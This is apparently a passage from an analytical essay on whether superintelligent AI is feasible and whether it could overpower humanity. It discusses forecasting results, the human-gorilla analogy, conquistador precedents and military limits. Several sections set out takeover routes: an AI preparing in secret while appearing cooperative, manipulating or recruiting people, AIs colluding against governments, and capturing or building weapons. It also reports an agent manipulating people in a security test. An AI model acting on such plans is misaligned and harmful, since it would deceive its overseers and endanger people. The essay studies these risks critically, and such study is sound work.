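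Forecasting is a useful case between mathematics and ordinary judgement. It requires weighing unclear evidence, but events eventually show who was right, and nobody can look up the answer beforehand. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance easily explains (*p* = 0.935). They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points, so enlarging the team with mostly weaker bots did not help.

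Within about a year the bots had caught up with skilled people at a task that depends on judgement, but they had not overtaken them. A tie in one season is too little evidence to tell whether they will.

### Newport's objection

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, does not think this progress leads to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) argues that nobody has any idea how to build a superintelligence or knows whether it is possible. If it is, he thinks it will take many key innovations, and "simply scaling LLMs won't be nearly enough" (LLMs are large language models). Some reply that language models will invent the missing parts themselves, which he regards as a version of Good's old argument that avoids the technical details. He adds that some of the most impressive AI systems, such as those that drive cars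 or predict protein shapes, have little to do with language models.

Newport is right that the success of language models in some fields doesn't establish a route to superintelligence. The weak results on judgement and the gap Naam found between tests and daily work support him. However, he is objecting to the claim that methods like today's are enough, which is stronger than the feasibility premise, and he leaves open whether superintelligence is possible. If he turned out to be right about language models, defenders of the argument for catastrophe would have to give up their early dates and look for another method, as they have done before.

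Newport's essay also doesn't explain which abilities are out of reach of language models, or why. Todd lists reinforcement learning, more computing time for each answer, and software that lets a model work as an agent as sources of progress separate from making models larger. If these count as key innovations, researchers have been making such innovations every few years. If they don't, Newport needs to describe what would, because otherwise he could explain any future success by saying that it took an innovation after all.

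### A Bayesian example

Bayes's theorem can combine these results. Suppose AI progress eventually stops in one of three places: *below* the level of skilled people at most tasks, *near* the level of the best people, or *far* above it. If it stops far above, the feasibility premise is true. If it stops at either of the lower levels, the premise could still be true, because people might be able to go further but choose not to. The example ignores that possibility.

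Every number here is invented. Someone starts with probabilities of 40% for *below*, 30% for *near* and 30% for *far*, then estimates how likely each result would be under each hypothesis.

| Result | Below | Near | Far | Which hypotheses it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons rise from one hour to 27 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | *Below* from the other two |
| AI solves famous open problems in mathematics | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | *Below* from the other two, and slightly *near* from *far* |
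| Bots tie with professional forecasters | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | *Below* from the other two, and slightly *far* from *near* |

Rising time horizons don't help decide between *near* and *far*, because AI has to pass through the same tasks on the way to either. The mathematical results favour *far* only slightly, since an AI no better than a great mathematician could also solve old problems by working on thousands of them without a break. *Below* gets 0.2 rather than a value near zero because machines can excel in one field and remain poor at most others, as chess programs did. A tie with professional forecasters slightly favours *near*. An AI that stops near the human level would keep scoring close to the professionals, whereas one on its way to far above them would be level only briefly.

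Multiplying each starting probability by its three likelihoods gives

- *below*: 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0032
- *near*: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.0576
- *far*: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.0576

Dividing each by their sum, 0.1184, gives about 3% for *below* and 49% each for *near* and *far*. The probability of *far* has risen by more than half, but all of that gain comes from the fall in *below*. The odds between *near* and *far* are even, as they were at the start.

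The multiplication is valid only if the results are independent once we know which hypothesis is true. They probably aren't, because similar models trained in similar ways produced all of them. Suppose AI is going to stop below human level at most tasks but is very good at anything a computer can check. Rising time horizons and mathematical breakthroughs would then tend to occur together. If the second result has a probability of 0.8 under *below* given the first, *below* ends at 10% instead of 3%, and the other two hypotheses get 45% each.

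It matters whether someone predicted a result or accommodated it, even though Bayes's theorem doesn't include that distinction, because people can easily adjust likelihoods once they know the result. Anyone who fills in the table in December 2026 already knows what happened and can choose numbers to suit a favourite hypothesis. Forecasts made beforehand limit that freedom. The survey median of 2054, for example, is good evidence that the mathematical results surprised most AI researchers, whatever they remember thinking now.

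### From checkable tasks to strategy and persuasion

To overpower people, an AI would need abilities that help in a conflict, and proving theorems is not obviously one of them. A strategist must choose among plans that may take years to show results, faces opponents who adapt, and usually can't try the same war or election again. Developers therefore can't train models in strategy the way they train them in mathematics, by rewarding success over millions of attempts.

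Forecasting gives the best evidence that the gains carry over anyway, since the bots caught up on questions about politics and economics. But strategy also requires judging what would happen under each option, and only the chosen option ever gets a result. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody yet knows whether AI can make such conditional forecasts well. Betting markets are closer to a contest, because a bot earns money there only when other traders are wrong. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), the founder of a forecasting company describes turning $35 into $2 million in seven months. That is impressive if typical, but the founder has a product to sell, and companies whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it.

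Developers can partly measure persuasion by checking whether a conversation changed someone's answer to a question, and they already train chatbots on what people approve of. An AI could therefore get a lot of practice at persuading people in short conversations. It would get far less practice at persuading a general to disobey orders or a government to give up control of its power grid, and the people involved would have time to consult others.

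Hacking is different because an attack on a computer system either gets in or fails, so developers can train models to hack much as they train them to program. Carlsmith also lists hacking among the abilities that are sources of significant power. Newport, who dismisses extinction, thinks that if the companies continue as they are, the harm to fear is "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

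## Human dominance over other animals as evidence

No AI has yet fought humanity for control, so there is no direct evidence about who would win. Many defenders of the overpowering premise argue instead from a case in which one species did gain control over others. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival depends on what people decide about logging, hunting and conservation. The argument has three premises:

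1. Humans control the fate of gorillas.
2. Humans have this control because they are more intelligent.
3. Superintelligence would stand to humans as humans stand to gorillas.

If all three are true, humanity's fate would depend more on superintelligence than on people.

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Russell (2019) asks whether people can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" alongside machines much more intelligent than they are, which he calls the gorilla problem. He remarks that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the human line about ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have essentially no future beyond what we allow them. He treats it as common knowledge that our control over other species results from our intelligence.

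Bostrom had made the same comparison five years earlier but described more steps between intelligence and control. In his version, a modest advantage in general intelligence led people to develop language, technology and complex societies, and each generation built on the achievements of the last. He traces the advantage to fairly minor changes in the brain, but he also credits growing populations, because "more people meant more ideas".

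Few people dispute that humans control the fate of gorillas. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of all mammals by weight. Our control over other animals has limits, since rats and mosquitoes thrive despite our efforts. People disagree much more about whether intelligence explains this control.

### Accumulated culture

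The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their success mainly to culture, meaning the tools, recipes and customs that accumulate over generations and that nobody could invent alone. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in a part of the Australian outback where the local Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they lacked their knowledge. They ate a local fern called nardoo without preparing it as the Yandruwandha did, and it probably made them ill.

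Henrich thinks culture also made our brains bigger. A big brain uses a lot of energy, so it is an advantage only if there is plenty to learn, but animals with small brains can't build up much knowledge for others to learn. He speculates that our ancestors overcame this problem when they began living on the ground. This freed their hands for tools and pushed them into larger groups, where they could copy one another. More know-how then favoured bigger brains, which in turn added more know-how.

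MacLean (2016) distinguishes what accumulated culture has done for humanity's collective abilities from how humans became so cultural. Culture can explain how people got to the Moon, but not why our ancestors began to accumulate it when the ancestors of chimpanzees did not. A difference in intelligence may be part of the reason. Henrich's account therefore counts against Russell's short version of the premise more than against Bostrom's, which already includes culture.

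Henrich also argues that only a large population can keep complicated skills. In a model he published in 2004, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. The most likely result is worse than the original by an amount *α*, but results vary, with a spread *β*, and a few people do better. In a population of *N* people, average skill changes in each generation by

−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

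Skill grows only if *N* is greater than e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577). If *α* is seven times *β*, *N* must be more than about 620 people. If the skill is harder to copy, so that *α* is nine times *β*, *N* must be more than about 4,550.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia after the last ice age. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there. They had about two dozen kinds of tools, while mainland peoples had hundreds. Earlier Tasmanians had made bone tools and eaten fish, but their descendants gave up both. Henrich argues that the population was too small to keep its more difficult skills. Critics reply that people probably used the bone tools to make warm clothing, which mattered less in a warmer climate, and that seals and shellfish may have provided more food for the effort than fish did.

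The evidence from Oceania is also mixed. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten island societies and found that larger populations tended to have more kinds of fishing tools. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. But Yap had 43 kinds for 4,800 people, while the Trobriand Islands had only 19 for 8,000. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that population size doesn't explain past changes in cultural complexity, partly because studies of hunter-gatherers often find no such link. The size of the population effect is therefore uncertain. The deaths of Burke and Wills still show that people depend on inherited knowledge, a more general claim that doesn't require a population effect.

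### Apes and toddlers

If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, they should do better at every kind of mental task. If humans evolved mainly to learn from one another, young children should outperform apes at social tasks before they do at other tasks. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reports tests of these predictions on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each participant completed 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. The results below are average percentages of correct responses.

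| Type of task | Example | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Tracking a reward under moving cups | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | Choosing the larger amount | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | Finding food by its rattle | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Social learning | Copying a solution someone has shown | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | Using a pointing gesture to find food | 72 | 57 | 55 |
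| Theory of mind | Working out what someone is trying to do | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees each scored 68% on the physical tasks. On the social tasks, children scored 74%, chimpanzees 36% and orangutans 33%. Social learning accounts for about two-thirds of the children's lead over chimpanzees, although each participant had only three social learning trials. This fits Henrich's account well, because copying is the skill that allows culture to accumulate.

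Herrmann and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that people are unusually good at understanding hidden causes in general, including the thoughts behind other people's behaviour. Children did better than chimpanzees on the three causality tasks that required a judgement before acting, though chimpanzees were much better at using a stick to reach food (74% against 23%).

*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* criticises studies that compare apes with children because the two groups differ in much more than species. Researchers test the apes in cages, prepare them differently from the children and test them at different ages. The chimpanzees in the 2007 experiment were ten years old on average, so many were close to adulthood, whereas the children had most of their mental development ahead of them. Equal scores at those ages don't show that adults of the two species would be equally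 good at physical tasks without culture.

Many apes in African sanctuaries are orphans, which might also affect their scores. *Psychological Health of Orphan Bonobos and Chimpanzees in African Sanctuaries* reports that 14 orphans did as well as 14 mother-raised apes on social tasks but worse on physical tasks. Losing a mother therefore probably doesn't explain the apes' low social scores, though a moderate effect could go undetected in groups this small.

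The tests may also be too crude to detect differences in general intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tasks to 18 monkeys, whose brains are much smaller relative to their bodies than those of apes. The monkeys performed largely like the apes, and chimpanzees beat the macaques only at spatial tasks and tool use. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds. If a test barely separates monkeys, ravens and chimpanzees, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence that they are equally intelligent.

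Social learning and individual intelligence may also evolve together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared two closely related species in zoos. Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones. One pair of species can't establish a general rule, but the result fits Henrich's view that animals with more to learn from others also evolve to be cleverer individually. The available evidence therefore favours a mixed explanation of human success, in which intelligence matters largely because it lets people learn from one another.

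### Grace's objection

Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) uses the cultural explanation against the argument for AI catastrophe. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is far more powerful because he inherited the discoveries of millions of people and can trade with millions more. An AI that had one human's intelligence and nothing else would be in Alice's position.

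The same reasoning applies to an AI somewhat more intelligent than any human. Someone twice as clever as everyone else gets a larger share of what society already produces, not technology that is twice as good. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and much of the work still remained after the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann joined. Grace thinks people who expect a slightly superhuman AI to invent superior weapons by itself are comparing it with one human when they should compare it with a whole society.

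Grace also doubts that intelligence usually brings control, even within a society. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, which is far from dominance. MIRI had earlier argued, in reply to Chollet, that people are too similar for such comparisons to be very informative. Grace answers that in chess, at least, the gap between the best and worst players is large compared with the gap between amateur play and random moves.

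However, Grace's best guess is that AI would easily beat people at drawing on humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating, which would put it in a better position than the comparison of individuals suggests. Language models have already absorbed much of what people have written. When one AI learns a skill, its owners can copy the skill to every other machine, whereas each new doctor takes years to train. The copies are exact, so in Henrich's model *α* is zero and AI needs no minimum population to keep a skill.

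Copies also reduce humanity's advantage in numbers. A thousand copies of an expert, each running at a hundred times human speed, would match the Manhattan Project's workforce in thinking time. But most of that workforce built and ran factories, and fast thinking cannot replace that work. Grace allows an exception for problems that depend on the best individual. If no human can solve a mathematical problem, society can't either, so the first AI to solve it surpasses both individuals and society. Some of the open problems that AI solved in 2026 are probably of this kind.

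How much power AI gains from its abilities also depends on its place in society. A person can earn wages, own property, vote and hold office. If AI can do none of these and its owners keep the proceeds of its work, it may contribute a great deal to technology without gaining much power. An AI that learned from text would also lack knowledge that exists only in habits, workshops and factories. People can remove these obstacles by giving AI more access, and they have a commercial reason to do so.

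Some critics doubt that an AI would need superior intelligence to overpower people. In *Domination*, Butterick suggests that an AI that dominates people might be "brutally stupid" and work like an advertising network, manipulating them and using them as its instruments. He proposes defining advanced AI by its ability to dominate humans, whatever its intelligence. That definition can't support the overpowering premise, because it assumes that the AI can take control. But if Butterick is right about manipulation, an AI could overpower people without having the advantage in intelligence that people have over gorillas.

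Any explanation of human control over other animals has to include collective ability, because people together accumulate and use knowledge far better than gorillas do. For the analogy to hold, AI systems together would have to do this far better than human society, including people who use AI as a tool. The analogy supports the claim that many AIs could displace people more directly than it supports the claim that one system could defeat everyone.

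The gap between people and AI might differ in kind from the gap between people and gorillas. People accumulate far more knowledge than gorillas, which accumulate almost none. Chimpanzees and other apes have local traditions, but these don't build up into science. An AI that accumulated knowledge faster than people would be better at something people already do, which need not be as decisive as being able to do it at all.

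### Differences between gorillas and people

Evolution has produced only one species with anything like our control, so the analogy generalises from a single case. Among other animals, greater intelligence doesn't reliably bring greater control. Grace notes that elephants are far cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. Control over other species seems to have appeared only after our ancestors passed a threshold. The human case doesn't show that there is another threshold above us, or how far above us it would be.

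Human dominance also took a long time. Bostrom estimates that in early prehistory, humanity took about a million years to increase its productive capacity enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC the same increase took two centuries, and now it takes ninety minutes. Human brains have changed little since 5000 BC, so better brains can't explain most of the later acceleration. A defender of the AI risk argument can reply that people had to discover nearly everything for themselves, whereas AI starts with their discoveries. Human history is therefore a poor guide to whether AI would gain power quickly or slowly.

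People design AI and can choose its goals, test it before release and restrict what it can access, whereas gorillas could do none of this with humans. Bostrom himself says we have the advantage of making the first move. People can also make laws, offer an AI something in exchange for its cooperation, and prepare defences with the help of other AI. These advantages give humans a better chance than gorillas had, but their value depends on people using them before AI becomes too capable to control.

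Another difference concerns motives. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI, because AI systems vary, some are more successful than others, and developers copy the successful ones. Natural selection tends to produce selfish animals that compete for resources, so he expects it to produce selfish AI. Boudry and Friederich reply that these conditions are only the minimum for natural selection, and that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Selection in nature is blind, whereas AI developers have foresight, can make large changes on purpose, and can borrow improvements from unrelated systems.

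Some writers compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Breeders choose which animals reproduce, so they can select for obedience and against aggression. Competition between AI companies could have the same effect if customers prefer AI that does what they ask. The danger would return if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing to survive. But breeders have also produced fighting dogs, so control over selection is reassuring only if the people in charge choose well.

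This objection is about what AI would want, so it doesn't address the overpowering premise, which is about what AI could do. Boudry and Friederich also leave aside the instrumental convergence thesis, which doesn't depend on any inherited drive for power. Harm can occur without such a drive. For example, people did most of the damage to gorillas because they wanted farmland, timber and meat, not because they wanted to dominate them.

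### The Spanish and Portuguese conquests

Conflicts between human societies avoid some of these differences, because both sides can plan, bargain and build defences. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, describes three cases from the early sixteenth century:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, and set out to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. In 1521 he and his allies took its capital, Tenochtitlan.
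- Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He captured the emperor in an ambush, gave orders through him, and later ruled through puppets.
- Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized important ports around the Indian Ocean from enemies who also had gunpowder.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with only somewhat better technology and strategy can sometimes conquer a large region quickly, even if it knows little about the region and its own members fight one another. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. If Kokotajlo is right, an AI could take over without first having more power than the rest of the world combined.

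Matthew Barnett objected in a comment on the post that disease explains the American cases. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths set off a civil war. Barnett cited estimates that smallpox killed 60% to 90% of the Inca population within a few years. Europeans also failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, when they had quinine against malaria. He inferred that resistance to disease mattered more than weapons or strategy, and that AI-designed pandemics would be a closer parallel.

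Kokotajlo replied that even after a 90% loss, the local forces would have far outnumbered the Spanish. Barnett thinks this arithmetic is misleading, because a society that loses most of its people also loses its leaders and its ability to organise. Kokotajlo answered that deaths by the time of the conquests were probably nearer 50%, and that the Black Death did comparable damage in Europe, yet as far as he knew no small bands of adventurers seized whole countries there. Epidemics played no part in Albuquerque's success, but he had more support from home and only wanted to hold ports.

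The order of events in Mexico partly supports both of them. Cortés captured the emperor and gained local allies before smallpox arrived, so disease doesn't explain these early successes. But the Aztecs then drove him out of the capital with heavy losses, and he took it only after the epidemic. Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, at first limited his conclusion to times of "chaos & disruption", then withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion hadn't changed.

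Local allies are harder to set aside. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Many of these warriors, such as the Tlaxcalans, were fighting against Aztec rule, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with them. For AI, the closest parallel is a war between groups of people in which one side relies on AI advisers and finds after its victory that the advisers are in charge. According to AI Impacts, Kokotajlo suggests this scenario himself. It requires divisions among people that AI can exploit, but such divisions are common.

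Looking only at successful conquests also gives a biased picture of the odds. The conquistadors had some serious failures, though Kokotajlo denies that they had many. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, led about 300 men inland in Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Hernando de Soto lost about half of his roughly 600 men in North America between 1539 and 1543 and founded no colony. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513. These cases count against the claim that a small force would win easily, though they don't refute the claim that it can win.

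The conquistadors were not more intelligent than the people they conquered. Kokotajlo attributes much of their advantage to experience, since the Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands and Pizarro probably learned from Cortés. Their victories are therefore evidence that conquest doesn't require a large difference in intelligence, but not that greater intelligence is enough. Neither an AI nor the people resisting it would have experience of an AI takeover, though the AI could study every recorded conquest. The Spanish also had a homeland that the Aztecs and Incas could not reach, whereas an AI would at first run on its opponents' computers.

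## Could a far more capable AI defeat human resistance?

An AI that runs on its opponents' computers would need a way to gain lasting control of land, factories and armies. Human dominance over other animals suggests that a large gap in ability can bring control, but an AI would face opponents who own everything it needs and have been warned of the danger. Defenders of the overpowering premise have proposed several routes to control, and critics have looked for where each would fail.

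### The proposed routes

Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI might have: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, doing technological research and earning money. An AI that excelled at one could use it to acquire others. In his takeover story, an AI becomes better than people at designing AI and improves itself until it has all six. It then prepares in secret while appearing cooperative, and acts openly only once nobody can stop it. Bostrom offers this as an illustration, since a superintelligence would presumably think of a better plan than he can.

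One route is new technology, since an AI that did decades of research in months might develop weapons that no army could counter. Yudkowsky often uses molecular machines as his example, while other writers suggest drone swarms or engineered diseases. According to the essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first dangerous technology will probably be one that people already foresee, because foreseen technologies are easier to develop. For example, H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, about thirty years before anyone built one.

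An AI could also recruit people to help it by paying them, threatening them, winning their affection or promising them a good position under its rule. It would not need many followers if they included a head of government.

An AI could also gain power through industry. If companies let it design, run and expand robotic factories, it would have the means to make weapons and maintain its own hardware without human workers.

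The last route is dependence. Ajeya Cotra argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, much as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already need AI to find and fix flaws as fast as other AI finds them. Auditors may come to need it against fraud, and the police against drones. Eventually, every country's armed forces would rely on AI to defend against every other country's AI. Cotra calls this "extremely precarious", because developers will probably train all these systems in similar ways, and the AIs on both sides might cooperate against both governments even if their goals differed.

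*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these routes. In the less hopeful of the scenario's two endings, American and Chinese AIs cooperate against the governments they are supposed to serve. A superintelligence called Consensus-1 then fills the land with factories and solar panels, and in 2030 it kills the people in its way.

A large enough number of human-level AIs could defeat human resistance without superintelligence, a route that Cappelen and colleagues call supernumerosity. In 2022 the writer Holden Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. If those copies found somewhere safe from shutdown, they could earn money, recruit allies and build weapons as a hostile nation would.

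A definition of superintelligence can assume part of what these accounts need to prove. MIRI defines it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military ones, so such an AI would defeat humans almost by definition. It is still an open question whether an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all *cognitive* tasks would also come to have superior military capacity, which depends on steel, fuel and soldiers as well as thought.

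### Weapons take time to build

Developing a new weapon takes thinking, but it also takes precise machinery, scarce materials, repeated tests, and know-how that workers gain only by making the weapon. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Much of the science needed for molecular machines doesn't exist yet. An attacker who needs a weapon to work the first time also has strong reasons to test it, and tests are hard to hide.

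Defenders reply that intelligence can partly replace experiment. A practised player finishes a video game many times faster than a newcomer, and an AI that learned more from each test would need fewer tests. Many technologies might give it an advantage, and only one would need to work.

Both points imply a shorter delay, but some delay would remain. By the formula for waiting time in research, if tests and construction made up a fifth of a fifteen-year programme, the programme would still take three years even with unlimited thinking speed, or seven and a half if they made up half. A hidden project would probably take longer, since it couldn't order parts or hire staff openly.

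Secrecy matters more to an AI than to a state. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* distinguishes weapons that work as public threats, such as nuclear missiles, from those that work only while nobody knows about them. A rogue AI would at first have to rely on the second kind, because people who discovered its plans could still switch it off. It would also have to survive retaliation. Although it would have no cities to protect, it would depend on data centres and power stations, which are large and cannot move.

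Kaveh (2026) makes the most recent version of the argument from physical limits in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*. Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, has always assumed that machines could surpass the best humans. But he finds the accounts of how they would kill us unrealistic, and says most scenarios cover this step in "two or three vague paragraphs". He argues that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, and that nobody could prepare a coordinated global attack without someone noticing.

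Kaveh also objects to the popular comparison between facing a superintelligence and playing chess against a much stronger player, who we can be sure will beat us even though we can't predict their moves. Chess players start with the same pieces and know all the rules. A strong program that starts without its queen can lose to someone it would otherwise beat easily. An AI that begins with no land, factories or soldiers also has a handicap, and nobody knows how large an advantage in skill would make up for it.

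The argument about secrecy is less convincing against *AI 2027*, the scenario Kaveh concentrates on. The AI there builds its factories openly. Governments want them because each fears falling behind the other, so people supply the land, materials and transport. The AI hides only what it intends to do with the factories, which the movement of supplies would not reveal.

The remaining question is how fast AI-run industry could grow. If it started at a thousandth of the size of all other industry, and the rest didn't grow, it would need about ten doublings to catch up. That would take two and a half years if each doubling took three months, and ten years if each took a year. At 3% annual growth, roughly the world economy's current rate, it would take more than two centuries. A takeover by 2030 would therefore require factories to multiply far faster than they ever have, though much slower growth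 would be enough for one later this century.

### Persuasion

Napoleon and Genghis Khan owed much of their power to personal presence and a record of victories. An AI that communicates by text or video may find these hard to match. A human front man could supply the presence, but the AI would then depend on that person's loyalty. Money is also a weak substitute, because governments can freeze bank accounts. An AI also may not be good at leading people, since many brilliant humans are bad at it.

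On the other side, many people in history have held power through a ruler without having any title themselves, though some lost it when the ruler stopped listening. Some users have also become deeply attached to chatbots. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), an update to the book of that name, mentions that an Anthropic agent manipulated people during a security test in July 2026. Tricking someone during a test doesn't show that an AI could lead a movement. But fraudsters get people to help them every day, and an AI that already had other means of gaining power might need only a few people to help it at the right moment.

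### Crewed, offline and slow to change

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, examines the military side in the most detail. He thinks an AI would have to capture the existing arsenal, build its own, or threaten or persuade armies into standing down. He concentrates on the claim that armed forces will hand over so much to AI that it could simply take their weapons.

The United States has more than two million troops, some 750 overseas bases, thousands of aircraft and tanks, and millions of small arms. Most of this equipment needs people to run it, sits behind physical security and has no connection to the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and guns. He says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid.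 Most drones that armies describe as AI-enabled still have human pilots, and people have to switch them on or load them onto catapults.

Before an AI could capture the arsenal, armed forces would have to replace much of this equipment, and they change slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made horse cavalry obsolete. The system that controls American nuclear weapons used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019.

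War can speed up the adoption of new weapons. Ukraine made few drones before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and within a few years it was making millions. Cotra's argument relies on this kind of pressure, because an army that expects to face AI-run opponents has a strong reason not to wait. *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here*, Jacobin's 2026 interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, reports that AI increasingly directs weapons with minimal human oversight. Steckler's account of the equipment is still correct for most of the American arsenal, but militaries can buy drones much faster than they can replace aircraft carriers.

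Slow change is also mainly a reason to expect a takeover later rather than never. Steckler thinks even a delay is valuable because it gives people time to learn more about the risks, which seems right if they act on what they learn. But if armies come to depend on AI by 2056, it won't help that tanks still had human crews in 2026.

A more serious weakness is that people who operate weapons depend on information from elsewhere. A crew can be loyal, offline and entirely human, and still fire at the wrong target because its headquarters believes a false report. In September 2026, CNN reported an incident during the war with Iran that involved the US military, false intelligence from AI and a Chinese ship. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, regards it as a real doomsday scenario that technology companies ignored in favour of imaginary ones. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight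 won't solve AI warfare's risks*, uses it to argue that a "human in the loop" does not remove the danger. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false, but people can't count on someone doing so every time. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, but the agreement doesn't cover the information that the people with that authority rely on.

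Nothing suggests that the AI in this incident was trying to start a war, so the incident is evidence about dependence on AI rather than takeover plans. It does show that an AI could influence armed forces without controlling any weapons. Ruling a country through that influence would be much harder than causing a disaster, because soldiers and officials would keep comparing what the AI told them with what they saw.

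The same war also gives the sceptics some support. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judges that strategic air power failed against Iran even with AI's help. Better targeting did not make a weaker opponent give in. However, people planned that campaign and AI only assisted them, so it is weak evidence about what an AI far more capable than any general could do.

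### Defenders with AI of their own

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that an AI with long-term goals of its own would face people equipped with other AIs, not people with only today's tools, as takeover stories often assume. People would use these AIs for short, well-defined jobs, such as finding flaws in software or designing equipment, and the two sides would be about equal at those jobs. The rogue AI's advantage would be in long-term strategy, where they expect extra skill to bring little benefit because the world is too unpredictable to plan far ahead. They point out that the leaders of large companies and countries are usually clever but rarely as gifted as the best mathematicians.

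This argument is a good answer to the idea of an AI that plans much further ahead than anyone else, but it works less well if the defenders' own AI is unreliable. Barak and Edelman find it reassuring that people would defend themselves with AI, while Cotra finds it frightening, because they disagree about whether people can trust the tools. An AI that checks one program for errors and then stops has little opportunity to betray anyone, but companies are working hard to build AI that does whole projects by itself. A defender who insists on approving every step would also be slower than the attacker, because they act at human speed.

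In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power to change the world around it. A capable AI has little power without money, access and authority, and people decide whether to provide them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to put less effort into making AI's goals safe in every situation and more into familiar precautions: limited permissions, audits, monitoring, and systems that fail safely. None of these requires people to be cleverer than the AI, just as a bank's managers don't need to be cleverer than its cashiers to limit what they can steal.

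They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because the world limits performance at both tasks more than the forecaster's or persuader's ability does. The forecasting prediction has held so far, but the Metaculus bots caught up with professionals so quickly that the next few seasons will be a stronger test of it.

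The main difficulty with limiting AI's authority is that companies have a commercial reason to extend it, and once one does, its competitors have to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and that accidents harm careless companies, as they have harmed some developers of self-driving cars. This answer works well for AI that makes mistakes from the start, because small accidents come before large ones. But an AI of the kind Bostrom describes would have no accidents while it prepared to act against humans, and its good record would persuade people to relax the limits.

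### Killing everyone is a different task

A 2025 study by RAND, an American research organisation, considered whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate. Its researchers could not show that AI would definitely be able to do so by any of these means, but they could not rule it out. People are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. A disaster that killed 99.99% of them would still leave about 800,000 alive.

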